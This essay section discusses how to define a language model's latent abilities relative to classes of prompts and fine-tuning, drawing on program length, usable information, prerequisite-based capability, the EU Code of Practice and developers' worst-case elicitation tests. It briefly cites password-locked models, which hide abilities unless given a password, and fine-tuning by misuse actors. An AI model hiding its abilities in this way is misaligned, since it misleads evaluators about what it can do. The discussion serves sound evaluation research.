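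An ability can look easier to reach than it is if we ignore the search for an intervention that brings it out. Suppose a model writes good programs only when the prompt contains a random 128-bit password. A program that supplies the password is very short, but somebody who had to guess it would need about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. Fine-tuning might bring out the ability without the password, as it usually did with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, but the length of the shortest program is the same whether or not it would. A useful class therefore needs to limit the search as well as the program's length. The cost of the search is known for some models. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) report in *Tina* that training and testing their best small reasoning model cost nine dollars.

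The count also depends on what it leaves out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count Python or its libraries, and they acknowledge that someone could cheat by hiding a whole solution in a library. They prove that switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program for one machine will run on the other with a translator added. But the translator may be longer than 4,358 bits, in which case the theorem does little to limit the change for programs of that size.

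A short program may even owe nothing to the model. If every coat problem has the same wording, one line of Python can pick out the price and the discount and divide. The program could ignore the model entirely, and every model would count as highly adaptable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information that a model contains about a task as a difference,

I(T, δ; M) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | M)

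where C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target without any model. For the coat problems with fixed wording, this difference is close to zero. For school mathematics in ordinary English it is presumably enormous, but nobody knows how to estimate C(T, δ), so the researchers rely on the conditional quantity alone.

None of this gives a threshold between revealing and building. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled value of b below which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off instead. Any threshold would misclassify some cases. The rules of the card game invented this morning fit into a few hundred bits, yet the model couldn't play without them. An adapter with a million weights takes 16 million bits, even if it only makes the model use a method it had already learned. The length of an intervention measures how much it contains,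 but not whether the model was missing something essential without it.

### A curve instead of a number

Program length puts prompts and adapters on a common scale, but it gives each model a curve, showing the best score at each length, rather than the single quantity of latent ability a realist might hope for. Two models' curves can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the program length.

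Suppose the prompts for models A and B take 5,000 bits and the fine-tuning takes five million. B can reach a score of 45% with at most 5,000 bits, while A needs more. A can reach 58% with at most five million bits, while B needs more. Any single number used to rank the two models, such as the bits needed to reach a chosen score, therefore depends on which point we choose on their curves of score against bits.

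Chemists face the same situation when they compare solubilities. Table salt is more soluble than potassium nitrate in ice-cold water but much less soluble in hot water. Solubility is still a real property, and each salt's curve of solubility against temperature is a fact about that salt, even though chemists choose the temperature for any one comparison. Similarly, once we have fixed the task and the machine that runs the programs, a model's curve depends only on its design and weights, and it would be the same if nobody ever measured it.

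So the realist can still claim that the model has a feature that exists before any test, but not that "latent ability" names a particular amount of it. One person may use the phrase for the steep rise in the first few thousand bits, and another for the long rise to the maximum. They can agree on every point of the curve and still disagree about how much latent ability the model has.

### Information that an observer can use

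Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already taken a similar approach in information theory. They imagine intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. In the standard theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. But a reader with ordinary computing power can use almost none of it.

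Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction methods that an observer may use. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average loss with which any method in V predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest after seeing it. The *usable information* in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For a language model, X could be its activations, Y a word's part of speech, and V the family of probes we permit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations may contain much information in a form too complicated for a simple predictor to use. The same activations then have more usable information for one family of probes than for another.

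Widening the family can't raise either loss, just as widening an intervention class can't lower the best score. But the difference between the losses can rise or fall. Suppose Y is "yes" or "no" with equal probability and X reveals which. Suppose also that V permits only two predictions, 90% "yes" and 90% "no". The lowest average loss is 1.74 bits without X and 0.15 with it, so X has about 1.58 bits of usable information. If V also permits a prediction of 50%, the loss without X drops to 1 bit and the usable information to 0.85. The loss without X is the baseline, and it improved here as it did when the tester measured latent ability from the best prompt.

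On this definition, computation can create usable information. Decoding a message adds no information for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it helps observers with limited power. This makes precise one form of revealing, in which the help only restates what the context already contains, as Lepori and colleagues' coordinates did. Help can also make a model do worse on a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the case-by-case version of the measure is negative when a model would do better to ignore its input.

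Usable information is easier to estimate than program length. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it from a sample with a known margin of error, as long as the family isn't too complex. The drawback is that someone has to choose the family, but Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the choice is explicit.

### Ability when earlier steps are supplied

A definition from Google DeepMind fixes the help more tightly still. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, study models that take in images and video as well as text. They split each task into smaller ones, some of which depend on the answers to others. In the coat problem, finding the fraction of the old price that is left is a prerequisite for finding the old price. They define a model's capability at a step X as

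Cap(X; a) = the probability of solving X when its prerequisites are in state a

Hu and colleagues call the result *natural* capability when the tester supplies nothing, *intrinsic* capability when the tester puts correct answers to the prerequisites in the prompt, and *resilience* capability when the tester puts in wrong ones.

The study tested 12 models on 10 tasks divided into 46 steps. On steps that call for reasoning, the models averaged 0.41 unassisted and 0.72 when given correct prerequisites. More than half of the errors on these steps had therefore started earlier, for instance in misreading a picture. On spatial steps and steps about the order of events, 72% to 75% of the errors remained even with correct prerequisites. Supplying only the most helpful prerequisite produced 84% of the gain from supplying them all.

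Each state permits just one intervention, so the tester doesn't have to search for the best. But the states are not nested classes, and they have no guaranteed order. Wrong prerequisites, for example, improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can guide a model's reasoning, much as examples with wrong labels can still identify a task.

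The word "intrinsic" is slightly too strong, because the score depends on which prerequisites the researchers listed. Dividing the task differently could give a different score. If the last prerequisite is nearly the whole solution, a model will have a high intrinsic capability at a step that hardly tests it. The comparison is still more useful than a single score because it helps show which step a model needs help with.

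### Classes in rules and published evaluations

Regulators already define abilities in roughly this way, though they don't use the term. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of measures for complying with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter on the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires developers to test models with state-of-the-art methods of bringing out their abilities, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and changes to the computing available while the model runs.

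The appendix then sets two minimum classes of intervention. Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario, and also match the expected use of the model, including equivalent tools and surrounding software. The same weights may have an ability relative to one class but not the other, for example if a criminal group fine-tunes a model whose ordinary customers only write prompts.

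The budgets are less definite. Appendix 3.4 calls for "adequate" computing and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The class also widens as researchers advance the state of the art, so a model with frozen weights may count as more able under the Code from one year to the next.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers need not disclose that decisions such as when to stop testing were choices. The decision to stop testing is part of what this report calls the search budget, and a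 low score means little unless that budget is known. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

OpenAI tested a wide class of interventions when it considered releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so testing prompts alone would have been too narrow. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology, and a programming environment with security puzzles for cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High"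 level of risk in both fields, and this contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The conclusion holds for attackers with similar methods and resources, but would be weaker for someone with the resources to do much more training, so the size of a tuning budget matters as much as the kind of tuning.

Even a product name may refer to a class of interventions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable blocks some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos allows. What "the model" can do in those fields therefore depends on its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports testing a variant with reduced safety training on running a simulated influence campaign. This test measures what someone might do without the usual refusals, rather than what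 a customer will see.

### The demand for a plain answer

Most people who ask what a model can do want a direct answer rather than a curve. They want to know whether it can translate a contract or help somebody make a weapon, and a reply that begins "relative to prompts under 1,000 words" sounds evasive. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found that companies report even the same benchmark with different versions, tools and settings. They put the models on Pokémon-style cards to make these differences easier to understand.

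Under the relative definition, people can still say what a model can do without always naming the class of interventions. Someone who asks whether sugar dissolves in water usually has a kitchen in mind, so the answer needn't mention temperature. Similarly, a customer who asks what a model can do usually means what it can do with ordinary requests, at the first attempt, in the product as sold. A tester can use that class as the default and name another only when it would change the answer.

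Ability can't fall as the class of interventions widens. If a model solves coat problems when somebody simply asks, it can also solve them relative to every wider class, so "it can" needs no further qualification. "It can't" needs the class specified, because a model that fails under plain requests might still succeed with better prompts or fine-tuning. A true limit on the best score in a wide class, however, applies to every narrower class within it. A company that tells customers its model can draft contracts therefore needs only to have tested ordinary requests. If it tells a regulator that the model can't help to make a weapon, it has to consider everything that a capable and determined attacker has the means to try.
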